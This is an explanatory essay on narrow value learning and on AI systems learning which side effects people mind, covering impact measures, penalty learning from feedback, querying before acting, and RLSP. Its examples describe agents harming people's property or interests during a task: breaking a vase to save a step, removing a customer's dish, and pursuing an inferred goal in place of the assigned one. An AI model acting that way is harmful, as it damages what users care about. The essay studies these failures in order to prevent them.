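# Learning which side effects to avoid as narrow value learning

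## What are side effects, and what separates narrow from ambitious value learning?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a side effect is a change that a system makes to the world that its task did not require. A negative side effect is one that people mind. Designers cannot list all of these in advance, so some researchers try to let systems learn from people which ones to avoid. This work is part of value learning, a wider field in which a system infers what people want from what they do or say, instead of starting with a finished specification. Researchers distinguish a modest form of value learning, called narrow, from a much more demanding one, called ambitious. It is not obvious which form a system needs in order to avoid side effects.

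*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a side effect. A robot has to move a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. It may well have detected the vase, but its choices depend only on the reward, and breaking the vase does not change the reward.

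Suppose the designer awards 1 point for delivering the box and subracts 0.01 for every step. The straight route, through the vase, takes 10 steps and earns 0.90. The route around the vase takes 12 steps and earns 0.88. A robot that maximises its score breaks the vase to gain 0.02 points, and it would do the same to a laptop or a sleeping cat. Amodei and colleagues make the general point that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about the others, so a tiny advantage for the task is enough to cause a major disruption.

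Taking off points for a broken vase protects the vase, but not the electrical socket the robot might short out or the wall it might gouge, and nobody can list every such item. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) collects cases from ordinary products. A self-driving car tuned for travel time may drive fast through puddles and soak people on the pavement. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and locked onto it, a problem that emerged only once people in Asia were using the machines. The paper also notes that detecting a change differs from recognising it as a bad one. A robot can detect that it has scratched a wall and still have no information that anybody objects to scratches. It can get that information from people, but not from better sensors.

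### Rewards, penalties and impact measures

In this literature, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick. A reward function assigns a number, r(s, a), to each action a in each state s, and the agent tries to maximize the expected total of these numbers. The total is usually discounted, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that search for a policy with a high total by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow.

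A penalty function is a learned score for how bad a side effect is, which designers weigh against the task reward. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider this practical because designers can keep a model that already does the task reliably and add the penalty to it. A redesigned reward function may worsen performance on the task or introduce new risks, so it needs to be tested again. They recommend adding a penalty only for side effects that are undesirable but not critical to safety.

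An impact measure is a fixed formula that penalises change, or the loss of options, in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where s′ is a baseline state (for example, the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing), d measures how far the actual state has moved from that baseline, and β sets how heavily the movement counts. They paired the vase with a second example, an agent that has to make an omelette. Breaking a vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, but the agent can go round the vase, while it cannot make an omelette with whole eggs. The hope is that one value of β will forbid the first and permit the second.

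In the earlier example with invented numbers, suppose each broken object counts as one unit of change and is penalized once. The robot goes around the vase when β exceeds 0.02, because the detour reduces its reward by only 0.02. An agent that earns 1 point for an omelette and must break three eggs will still cook if β is below one third. When β is between those two values, the formula gives the desired result in both cases without anyone having to specify what a vase is.

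However, the formula penalises breaking a vase somebody loves exactly as much as breaking one that was about to be thrown away. The choice of baseline can also cause bad behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent penalised for any departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt, because a person eating it is an irreversible change. Amodei and colleagues had already pointed out that side effects are a stand-in for the harm an agent does to other people's interests, and that there is no reason to avoid a side effect everyone likes. A learned penalty targets those interests directly, but it needs information about what people mind, which value learning is meant to provide.

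### Christiano's two extremes

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the vase paper with Amodei, observed that people mean different things by a system that "learns what I want". He described a spectrum with narrow value learning at one end and ambitious value learning at the other.

In ambitious value learning, the system learns a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes well enough that it could keep pursuing them after the person died. If humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the sort of civilisation that people would have wanted. It might spend months or years on subgoals very different from those the person would have chosen, on the grounds that they serve the person's real aims better.

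At the narrow end of value learning, the system learns what a person is trying to do now and the preferences that guide how they do it. Most of these preferences are instrumental, meaning that the person wants something for what it leads to, rather than terminal, meaning that they want it for its own sake. A narrow system may correct a mistake that its user would recognise as a mistake, but it does not pursue wildly different short-term projects to serve what it takes to be the user's deeper good.

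In the vase example, a narrow learner only needs to find out that the owner would be annoyed to see the vase broken. An ambitious learner has to find out what role the vase plays in the owner's life, and it might get rid of the vase if it concluded that the owner would, on reflection, be happier with fewer possessions. Someone could reasonably want a narrow learner in the house before an ambitious one.

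Christiano's examples of narrow value learning are modest. The system learns that its user is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a particular bug without introducing new problems. Each example combines a task with side effects to avoid, and the side effects are the open-ended part. "Tuesday" is easy to check, but "inconveniencing anyone" covers an unlimited number of people and ways of annoying them, much as "vase" stood for everything breakable in the room. So on Christiano's account, narrow value learning includes some competence about side effects from the start, since an assistant that books the appointment but upsets three colleagues has not learned what its user was trying to do. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on similar office chores, such as moving a meeting, where sending unrequested invitations to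 outside guests counts as a violation, and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs.

### Shah's definition

Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Berkeley, defined narrow value learning differently in his 2019 essay *What is narrow value learning?* He described it as producing the behaviour people want in some narrow domain, without expecting it to generalise to novel circumstances. This definition concerns the system's behaviour and leaves open whether the system represents anyone's preferences internally. Shah chose it to include imitation learning, in which a system copies its supervisor. Copying limits the system to the supervisor's level. A system that learns from people's judgements of behaviour can exceed that level, because people can often tell whether something was done well without being able to do it themselves.

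By this standard, nearly all the work on learning preferences is narrow, including most work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone who is presumably pursuing it. Narrowness also becomes a matter of degree. Shah ranks systems by the range of situations in which they behave sensibly. A system that learns which food a person likes ranks low, and one that works out a person's life goals and helps with them over the short and long term ranks far higher. A system at the top would behave well in every possible situation, which is close to the goal of ambitious value learning. Shah conceded that the two don't match exactly, because he had defined ambitious learning as a way to specify the best behaviour, and narrow learning by the behaviour one actually gets. The most general narrow learner is therefore equivalent to an ambitious one plus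 some practical means of carrying out what it has specified.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that the two definitions do not cover the same systems. A program that only copies a person's actions counts as narrow value learning under Shah's definition, but it seems not to under Christiano's, since it learns no goals. Shah agreed that the definitions differ but said that both seemed to him to describe the same thing, because a program that copied a person well enough to work effectively in a domain would need to have learned that person's instrumental goals.

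For most purposes, the two definitions can be treated as one concept, but they can classify the same system differently, and side effects are a likely case. Christiano's definition depends on which preferences the system learns, while Shah's depends on where its behaviour has to hold up. Suppose a system has learned only that "the owner does not want things broken", and then applies this preference in factories, hospitals and new kinds of buildings. What it has learned is still narrow in Christiano's sense. In Shah's sense, its users now need something much more general, which its training did not guarantee.

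### Why the ambitious end is hard

Shah described the ambitious project more fully in *What is ambitious value learning?*. The system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour, which scores outcomes or whole histories by what humans care about. It then maximises that function, aiming to do better for people than they could do for themselves. To isolate the difficulty, Shah assumed unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated situation with false memories of how they got there. Even then, he thought the project was difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for.

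Part of the trouble is that people's answers are inconsistent. Christiano gives the example of weighing one's own welfare against that of others, and doubts that there is any unified fact about "what I want" in many such cases. In the discussion under Shah's essay, one reader worried that different life experiences would give a person different values, so simulating many lives for someone would not reveal one consistent set. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are today, but granted that even life goals they have thought through may depend on which moral arguments they happen to hear. Another reader hoped that such arguments would rarely overturn what a person now values most, which may be true, but nobody in the exchange could show it.

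Unfamiliar situations make this worse. The ambitious learner is supposed to judge circumstances that no one has met, and Shah notes that people have not yet developed criteria for judging them. Christiano mentions population ethics (how to compare futures with different numbers of people), the question of which kinds of creatures matter, and unforeseen technologies.

A system meant to do better than people must also know which of their actions were mistakes. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Shah, said that one can either assume that people pursue their goals optimally, which is false, or program in exactly how they fall short, which nobody knows. The usual compromise, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that a person picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. This makes better actions likelier and serious mistakes rare, but people's real mistakes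 are more systematic than the model assumes.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that observing people's behavior is not enough to determine what they want. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behavior, including mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, there is some planner that produces that policy from that reward function.

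A man who knocks over a vase while crossing a room may value the vase and be clumsy. He may have intended everything he did and carried it out perfectly, or he may want nothing and move by fixed habit. He may also want the opposite of everything he does, and reliably choose the action that is worst by his own values. His behaviour fits all four explanations, and watching him longer can't rule out the last three.

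Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because the absurd explanations are among the simplest. Once one has described the man's behaviour, adding "and that is just what he wanted" makes the description barely longer. For any sensible account of his wants, there is also an account of about the same complexity with all the wants reversed. They call these results semi-formal, since complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and a contrived enough language would reverse the ranking. They conclude that a learner needs "normative" assumptions about people's wants or errors, which it cannot get from observation alone.

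Later work has not produced an agreed model of error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists a model of people's bounded rationality, meaning their limited capacity to reason, as an ambition for the field. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) call the existing models far from accurate and cite findings that a wrong model can badly distort the inferred rewards. Their own method avoids specifying such a model by training on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, and it should work well on behaviour of the same kind. Somebody can supply known rewards for a robot's reaching task, but not for what humanity ultimately values.

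The proof also covers narrow learning, since crossing a room is a policy like any other. Narrow learning can still work because it requires less. A system can copy someone's behavior without separating what they want from their mistakes, and in a small enough domain people are close enough to rational that a crude model of their errors is enough. Christiano thinks this kind of inference can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city. A system that asks people whether they would mind a broken vase also makes a normative assumption, that people are right about what they would mind, but this seems safe to assume for vases.

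It is harder to say whether learning to avoid side effects in general counts as narrow value learning. Christiano's appointment example treats it as narrow, and he has argued that narrow learning can achieve more than it first appears. Yet a side effect can be anything the task left out, and some researchers think nobody can identify the important ones without knowing what people value. It remains an open question whether a system can learn which side effects people mind while learning only their working preferences, and whether that will be enough once it meets situations its teachers never showed it or becomes more capable than they are.

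## What does a system learn when people tell it which side effects they mind?

The most direct way for a system to learn which side effects people mind is for people to tell it. Researchers have tried two main versions of this. In one, the system starts by treating all its actions as acceptable, then learns from people's objections. In the other, it starts by assuming that any change might bother someone, and asks permission for the few changes that would help most. Inferring people's wishes from how they have already arranged their surroundings is a separate line of research.

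### Learning a penalty from feedback

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, developed the version that learns from objections. Their main example is a robot that must push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The robot's model of the room includes everything that affects how long this takes but does not include dirt, so the robot pushes the box over a rug whenever that is the shortest route.

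The robot learns a penalty function from feedback. It puts the task first and uses the penalty only to choose between plans that do the task well enough. How well is enough depends on the slack, written δ, which is the most expected task reward the user will give up to reduce side effects. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtracted their impact measure from the task reward.

The robot earns 0.90 by going through the vase and 0.88 by going around it. If the slack is 0.02 or more, both routes are good enough, and the penalty for breaking a vase makes the robot choose the detour. If the slack is 0.01, only the straight route qualifies, and the robot breaks the vase however large the penalty is. This is why Saisubramanian and colleagues reserve the method for side effects that are not critical to safety.

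The planner applies the slack one action at a time. Let Q₁(s, a) be the total task reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then does the task as well as possible. The planner keeps action a only if

max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s, and γ is the discount factor. Among the actions that remain, it looks for the plan with the lowest expected penalty. The factor (1 − γ) is there because a loss of (1 − γ)δ at every step adds up, after discounting, to δ. This makes the rule stricter than the overall limit. A detour whose whole cost falls at a single turning can fail the test even though the total loss is within the slack.

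Users may not know what slack to choose, so the paper includes a way to calculate it. The program plans the task normally and records the expected reward, then deletes every action that causes a side effect and plans again. The difference between the two rewards is the least task performance the user must give up to avoid all side effects, which is 0.02 for the vase. If no plan remains after the deletions, the side effects are unavoidable and the user has to set the slack. The program can only do this calculation after it has learned which actions cause side effects.

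The procedure also ignores whether the last reduction in the expected penalty is worth the task value lost. Suppose giving up a quarter of the task's value leaves an expected penalty of 3, and giving up half brings it to zero. Many users would give up only a quarter, but the procedure gives up half.

### What each kind of feedback gets wrong

To learn the penalty, the robot collects judgements about particular actions in particular states, then fits a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the penalty from features of the state. This lets the robot apply a judgement about one patch of rug to other patches. It then plans again using these predictions.

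Ideally, the robot would pick actions at random and a person would state the exact penalty for each. But few people could say whether the penalty for a dirty rug should be 5 units or 10. More realistic forms of feedback only separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. The program then gives acceptable actions a penalty of zero and unacceptable ones the largest penalty in the problem.

When a robot learns from approval, it proposes randomly chosen actions and a person says yes or no to each. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared a strict person, who rejects every action with a side effect, and a lenient one, who rejects only the severe cases. A robot trained by the strict person can't tell a small splash from a soaking, while one trained by the lenient person never learns that a small splash bothers anybody. A single action is also hard to judge without seeing what the robot is doing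 overall.

With corrections, a person has to watch the robot the whole time it works, stop it when it is about to do something unacceptable, and name an acceptable action. The robot then treats every other action in that state as unacceptable, which is wrong whenever more than one action is acceptable.

Demonstrations take less supervision. The person performs the task a few times, and the robot compares each demonstrated action with the one it had planned. Wherever the two differ, it infers that its own action would have caused a side effect, rather than copying the person. So if the person goes left around a table out of habit, the robot wrongly infers that going right causes a side effect. It also learns nothing about places the demonstrations didn't reach.

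The last option involves no person during learning. The robot explores, usually in a simulator, by following its plan and sometimes trying a random action instead, and it receives a penalty whenever it causes a side effect. A designer must write those penalties into the simulator beforehand, so the robot learns the designer's estimate of what users mind, which may be wrong.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested all of these in two simulated worlds, each a 15-by-15 grid with five layouts. In the first, the robot pushed its box over surfaces where this caused severe damage (a penalty of 10), mild damage (5) or none. In the second, a car drove among puddles. It lost 1 point per move when driving fast and 2 when driving slowly, but driving fast through a puddle splashed water, with a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian was nearby and 5 otherwise.

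Corrections needed the fewest samples, since each one includes an acceptable alternative. Exact penalties and strict approval reduced side effects considerably after 500 samples. Lenient approval did worse because it left out the mild cases. Demonstrations were better than no feedback but did not reliably minimise side effects even with more samples, partly because they supplied too few examples of harm, and partly because the person sometimes demonstrated an action slower than the robot's slack allowed.

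Robots learned similarly well whether they tried a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. They mostly saw the area around their original route, but this was usually the area they needed to know about. Raising the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated value tended to reduce side effects and barely changed how well the robots performed their task.

The ranking seems to help when the learned penalties are imperfect. For comparison, Saisubramanian and colleagues put penalties learned from random queries into a weighted sum like that of Krakovna and colleagues, which performed poorly at every feedback budget. With a perfect model of the side effects, the same weighted sum did much better, and sometimes about as well as an agent that knew everything.

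Strict approval had worked well, but it became a handicap when the researchers arranged the box world so that every path caused some damage. The robot then had to choose the lesser harm, but it had learned from strict approval to treat all harms as equal. For these tests, the researchers set the slack at 15% of the expected task cost, because avoiding side effects, where possible, had usually added no more than that.

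In both worlds, the robot learns a small set of numbers. The box robot predicts penalties from whether it is pushing the box and which of three surfaces it is on, which makes six combinations. The preference is the user's, and the formal definition of the penalty includes a term for that user's tolerance, so two households could teach the same robot different penalties. But designers supply the task, a reliable model of how to do it, and the features, and the robot could not learn to spare the rug without a feature for the surface.

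The designers also consider only side effects that follow immediately from a single action and happen every time. Harm that builds up over a sequence of actions fits only if it can be split into a separate penalty for each action. When learning can't help, for instance because a rug covers the whole floor, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that the user rearrange the room. If the user removes the rug, the robot plans again without learning that anyone minded the side effect.

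### Asking before acting

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) starts from the opposite default, in which the robot must not change anything unless it knows the user permits the change.

The robot represents the world as a list of features, such as its own position, whether each door is open, whether a carpet is clean and where each box stands. It knows all the features and how its actions affect them, but not which changes the user would mind, so it sorts the features into free, locked and unknown. If its task is to turn off a switch, the switch and its own position are free. A vase that the user has warned it about is locked. The carpet, boxes and doors are unknown.

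Until told otherwise, the robot treats every unknown feature as locked. It looks for the best plan that changes no locked or unknown feature, which Zhang and colleagues call the safely-optimal policy. They find it with linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a total under constraints. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action a in state s. The program maximises the sum of x(s, a)·r(s, a), subject to x(s, a) = 0 for every state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed. The resulting plan is safe but may be very slow, and sometimes no such plan exists.

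Asking the user about every unknown feature would be tedious, so Zhang and colleagues first discard the features whose answers could never matter. The program finds the best plan assuming that all unknown features are free to change, and notes which ones the plan changes. It then locks various combinations of those features and plans again, continuing until no new features turn up. In their example, the robot's best plan is to cross a carpet. If the carpet is locked, the next best is to open a door and perhaps move one of two boxes. No best plan involves a third box or another door, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them. The four relevant features have 16 combinations, and a shortcut lets the program skip 11 of them.

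The user may not have the patience for even the relevant questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider a robot that can interrupt the user once, to ask about at most k features. It chooses them by worst-case regret. Write q for the features it asks about and C for the features that are actually free in the user's mind. Let u(q, C) be the value of the best plan the robot can safely follow after hearing the answer. The regret of having asked q instead of some other question q′ is

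u(q′, C) − u(q, C)

and the worst-case regret of q is the largest value this takes over all q′ of the same size and all possible C. The robot asks the question whose worst-case regret is smallest, which is called the minimax-regret question.

In an invented example, a robot has to reach a switch, and each step incurs a penalty of 1. The unknown features are a rug, a box and a door. The fastest route takes 8 steps, but it dirties the rug and moves the box. A route through the door takes 12 steps and changes only the door. A third route takes 15 steps and changes only the rug. A route that changes nothing takes 20. The robot may ask about one feature.

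| Feature asked about | Steps if the user says yes | Steps if the user says no | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 12 | 20 | 5 |
| Rug | 15 | 20 | 8 |
| Box | 20 | 20 | 8 |

If the robot asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is off limits and the rug is not. The robot then walks 20 steps, when asking about the rug would have let it walk 15, so the regret is 5. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that the rug is off limits and the door is not, and the regret is 20 − 12 = 8. Asking only about the box is useless because the only route that moves the box also dirties the rug. So the robot should ask about the door, even though the fastest route, at 8 steps, doesn't use it. That route doesn't affect the regret, because regret only compares a question with others the robot could have asked, and no single question could have shown that the route was safe.

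A greedy method that starts from the fastest route can also choose badly when the robot may ask about two features. Here it would pick the rug and the box, with a worst-case regret of 8, over the rug and the door, with 7. The gap is much wider in a three-carpet example from Zhang and colleagues' slides for the paper, where one pair of carpets has a worst-case regret of 10 and another has 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method over 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty and crossing bare floor carried a random one, so the robot could benefit from permission to cross carpets. Their algorithm always found the minimax-regret question, much faster than checking every possible question. The greedy method was even faster and did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but it fell behind as that number grew.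 When the robot could ask about almost all of them, even random choices were good. Choosing carefully helped most between these extremes, for example when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

Choosing a poor question does not make the robot unsafe. If a rough approximation leads it to ask something unhelpful, it keeps to its slow but safe plan. This is an advantage over penalty learning, where a gap in the feedback leaves the robot free to do damage. But the same caution can leave the robot unable to act at all. Zhang and colleagues took up this problem in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, where the robot asks as few questions as possible to find a safe plan or prove that there isn't one. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that a robot that stops when side effects are unavoidable is no use to someone who would accept a little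 damage to get the job done.

This robot learns less than a penalty learner does. It gets a yes or no for each feature it asks about, with no measure of how much the user minds, and the basic method assumes that permission to dirty one carpet is no evidence about whether it may dirty the next. It also needs more in advance than a penalty learner, because it must start with a complete model of how its actions change the world, including all the features the user might care about.

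The answers also mix preferences with facts. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the boxes might contain fragile objects, and the user knows what is inside but the robot doesn't. "Don't move that box" could mean that the user never wants boxes moved, or that this one is full of glasses. The robot is right to leave the box alone for now in either case, but it can't tell which is true, and the difference would matter once someone unpacked the glasses.

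### Choosing the question and its format

Zhang and colleagues choose what to ask about but always ask for permission in the same form, while Saisubramanian and colleagues compare several forms of feedback but use one at a time. *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the robot choose both the situations it asks about and the format of the answer. The formats include approval, corrections and demonstrations, as well as annotated versions of approval and corrections in which the person also says whether the side effect was mild or severe.

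The robot first groups states with similar features, because side effects tend to depend on features and not on exact positions. It samples some states from every group, and takes more from groups where recent feedback contradicted its predictions. It then chooses the format f with the highest score:

ψ(f) / (V(f) · C(f)) + √(log t / (n(f) + ε))

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in format f, and C(f) is the effort this takes. V(f) measures how far the robot's predictions differ from the person's answers after it has learned from that format, so a low value means the robot learned well from it. The second term favours formats the robot has rarely used. In that term, t is the number of rounds so far, n(f) is the number of times the robot has received format f, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

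In the experiments, demonstrations had a probability of 0.60 and a cost of 5, so ψ/C is 0.12. Approval had a probability of 0.50 and a cost of 9, so ψ/C is about 0.056. Ignoring the second term, the robot will ask for approval only if V for approval is less than half of V for demonstrations. These probabilities and costs were assumed, not measured, and some look odd. For example, annotated corrections have a cost of 6 and plain corrections a cost of 8, although annotated corrections require more from the person.

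The researchers measured how well the robot learned from each format to classify actions as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful. The results below are for a simulated room with vases, where breaking a vase on a carpet counts as mild and on a hard floor as severe. An F1 score is 1 if the robot finds every case in a category with no false alarms, and 0 if it finds none.

| Feedback | Accuracy | F1, mild | F1, severe |
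|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated corrections | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive choice | 95.67% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Corrections | 83.00% | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Approval | 73.90% | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Demonstrations | 70.83% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

None of the plain formats taught the robot to recognise mild side effects, because they can't express severity. More surprisingly, annotated approval scored exactly the same as plain approval. The adaptive robot did no better than one that always received annotated corrections, so the case for adaptive choice is mainly practical. People will not always be available to correct a robot, and designers don't know in advance which format will work best. Demonstrations were more useful before corrections when the robot could avoid the vases, and after corrections when it couldn't.

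With a feedback budget of 400, in the room where the robot could avoid the vases, the average number of severe side effects fell from 4.22 to 0.05, and the average task cost rose only from 35.62 to 37.68. In a box-pushing world, where wrapping the box first prevented all damage, the adaptive robot caused no side effects.

Yet in that box-pushing world, the same robot's F1 score for severe side effects was 0. It avoided severe damage without learning to recognise it as severe. It probably mistook severe harm for mild harm, but wrapping the box takes only one step, so even the smaller penalty was enough to make the robot wrap it. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned what people mind. A high accuracy score can be just as misleading. In Freeway, an Atari game about a chicken crossing a busy road, a robot that learned from recordings of people's gaze reached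 98.68% accuracy with an F1 score of 0 for severe side effects. There were about 300,000 harmless states and 4,000 harmful ones, so a program that labelled every state harmless would be about as accurate.

Adaptive querying also drops the slack, which limits how much task performance may suffer. The robot instead adds the task reward and the learned penalty with fixed weights. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) extended the tests to four simulated worlds and concluded that the method did not substantially affect task performance. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the paper's results for the vase room where damage was unavoidable. The average task cost there rose from 36.0 to 63.0, which a slack of 15% would not have allowed. An agent with full knowledge of the side effects had a cost of only 54.46.

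Simulated people supplied the answers in most of these experiments. The journal version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), adds a pilot study with 12 participants in a simulated grid and a study with 30 participants and a real robot arm. In the paper's running example, the arm moves a block to a bin, and hitting a cardboard box on the way is a mild side effect while hitting a glass bowl is a severe one. In the studies, the system learned from each person beforehand which feedback formats they were willing to use. The paper reports that adaptive querying produced informative feedback and sped up learning. The method still assumes that any answer people give is immediate and accurate. If someone approves an action without looking closely, the robot learns that the action is harmless and may treat it as harmless wherever the features look the same.

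## What can be inferred about side effects from the world people have already arranged?

Feedback takes up people's time. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, point out that one well-known method requires a person to compare 750 pairs of video clips to teach a simulated animal to run forwards. They describe another source of information, the way people have already arranged the world, which requires no extra effort from anyone. Someone who walks into a room and finds an elaborate house of cards will take care not to knock it down, even if they have never seen one before. A house of cards doesn't form by chance, so somebody must have worked on it, and they would hardly have done so if they didn't care about it.

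An intact vase can be evidence in the same way. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turns this reasoning into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). In the paper's main example, Alice has been moving around a room with a vase in the middle. She asks a new robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase. If she had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it already. If she had not cared, she would probably have knocked it over while taking the short way across. The best explanation for the intact vase is that she has been avoiding it.

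### Inferring a reward from one state

RLSP describes each state s by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice is standing on a carpet. Her reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ·f(s), and the robot has to infer the weights θ. It observes only the state it finds when it starts work, s₀, and assumes that Alice had been acting for T steps before that. If her weights were θ, the probability of finding s₀ would be

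p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

where τ is one possible past, meaning a sequence of states and actions, and the sum runs over every past of T steps that ends in s₀. To get the probability of a single past, RLSP starts with the chance of its first state. For each later step, it multiplies by the chance that Alice would choose that action and the chance that the action would have that result.

RLSP assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational, so her probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward she can expect if she takes it.

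Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice has crossed the room three times. Each time she could go straight through the vase, or round it on the left or the right, and either detour loses her 1 point for effort. We assume for simplicity that she considers each crossing separately. Three routes and three crossings make 27 possible pasts, and the vase survives in 8 of them. If breaking the vase would lose her 4 points, each detour has a weight of exp(−1), or 0.368, and the straight route has a weight of exp(−4), or 0.018. Her chance of going round the vase on each crossing is therefore 0.736 / 0.754, or about 0.976.

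| Alice's attitude to the vase | Points for breaking it | Chance it survives one crossing | Chance it survives three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants it intact | −4 | 0.976 | 0.929 |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 0.424 | 0.076 |
| Wants it broken | +2 | 0.091 | 0.0007 |

If the robot initially assigned equal probability to the three attitudes, it should now be about 92% confident that Alice wants the vase intact. After a single crossing, it would have been 65% confident.

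Suppose the left-hand detour crosses a carpet. The vase survives whichever side Alice takes, so the robot learns almost nothing about whether she likes carpets. It learns a little because liking carpets would make the left-hand detour more attractive, and so make the vase slightly more likely to survive. In the researchers' vase room, where most of the possible routes ran over carpet, RLSP inferred a small, spurious liking for carpets.

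RLSP adjusts θ gradually to make s₀ more probable, rather than choosing from a short list of attitudes like the one in the table. For each possible past, it calculates the change in θ that would make that past more likely, then averages these changes, giving more weight to the more probable pasts. In the example, a harsher penalty always makes an intact vase more likely, so this process alone would keep raising the penalty forever. RLSP therefore also uses a prior that favours small weights.

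### Combining the inferred reward with the task

The inferred reward will usually rate s₀ itself as the best state, since RLSP assumes that Alice was aiming for it. A robot that followed only this reward would tend to do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add the reward for the stated task:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_task

where λ sets how heavily the task counts. In the earlier box-moving task, going round the vase cost the robot 0.02 points. If the inferred penalty for a broken vase is 4, the robot goes round as long as 0.02λ is less than 4, so λ must be below 200. But suppose Alice also asks it to clear a table, for 1 point, and the inferred reward rates the table as it stands 4 points above a cleared one. The robot will clear the table only if λ is above 4. Any value between 4 and 200 works for both jobs, but a robot in a real home has no obvious way to find that range. In the experiments,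 the researchers tuned λ for each method.

The conflict is hard to avoid, because people usually give a robot a task when they want something to change. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, give the example of a messy room, where the inferred reward won't favour tidiness even if Alice has asked the robot to tidy. Ideally, they say, the robot would notice such conflicts and ask her what to do. They also suggest separating the task Alice was doing ("go to the black door") from the things she wanted to leave unchanged while doing it ("don't break the vase"), and giving the robot only the second part. RLSP doesn't attempt this separation, but observing several people might make it possible, because people have different tasks but share many background preferences.

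### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five small gridworlds against three alternatives. The first used only the task reward. The second added a penalty for any change in the features of s₀. The third used Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability measure, which penalises making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. In these tests, RLSP was given Alice's starting point.

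| World | Task reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple picking | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy version | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard version | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
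| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The researchers designed these worlds to show what RLSP can and cannot do, so the reasons for its successes are more informative than their number. In the second world, a toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that must avoid any change steps on the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP gives the train's position no weight, since the train would have moved whatever Alice wanted.

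In the apple world, the robot has no stated task. The basket was empty when Alice began and now holds two apples. RLSP infers that she wants apples in the basket, so the robot picks more. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, this may be unwelcome in practice, because a robot might do a job it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

In the battery world, a train stops after 10 steps without a new battery. One of the two spare batteries is gone, and the train is running. RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run, but also that she dislikes having batteries around, because the two preferences fit the evidence almost equally well. The robot behaves correctly despite the second inference.

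RLSP fails when the vase is far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken. In the invented example, suppose that going past the vase would have left her 8 points worse off instead of 1 point better off. The chance that the vase survives a crossing is then above 0.997 for all three attitudes, so its survival is hardly evidence for any of them. The robot's route passes the vase, and the robot breaks it. Alice may care about this vase as much as the other one, but she has never had to go out of her way to protect it.

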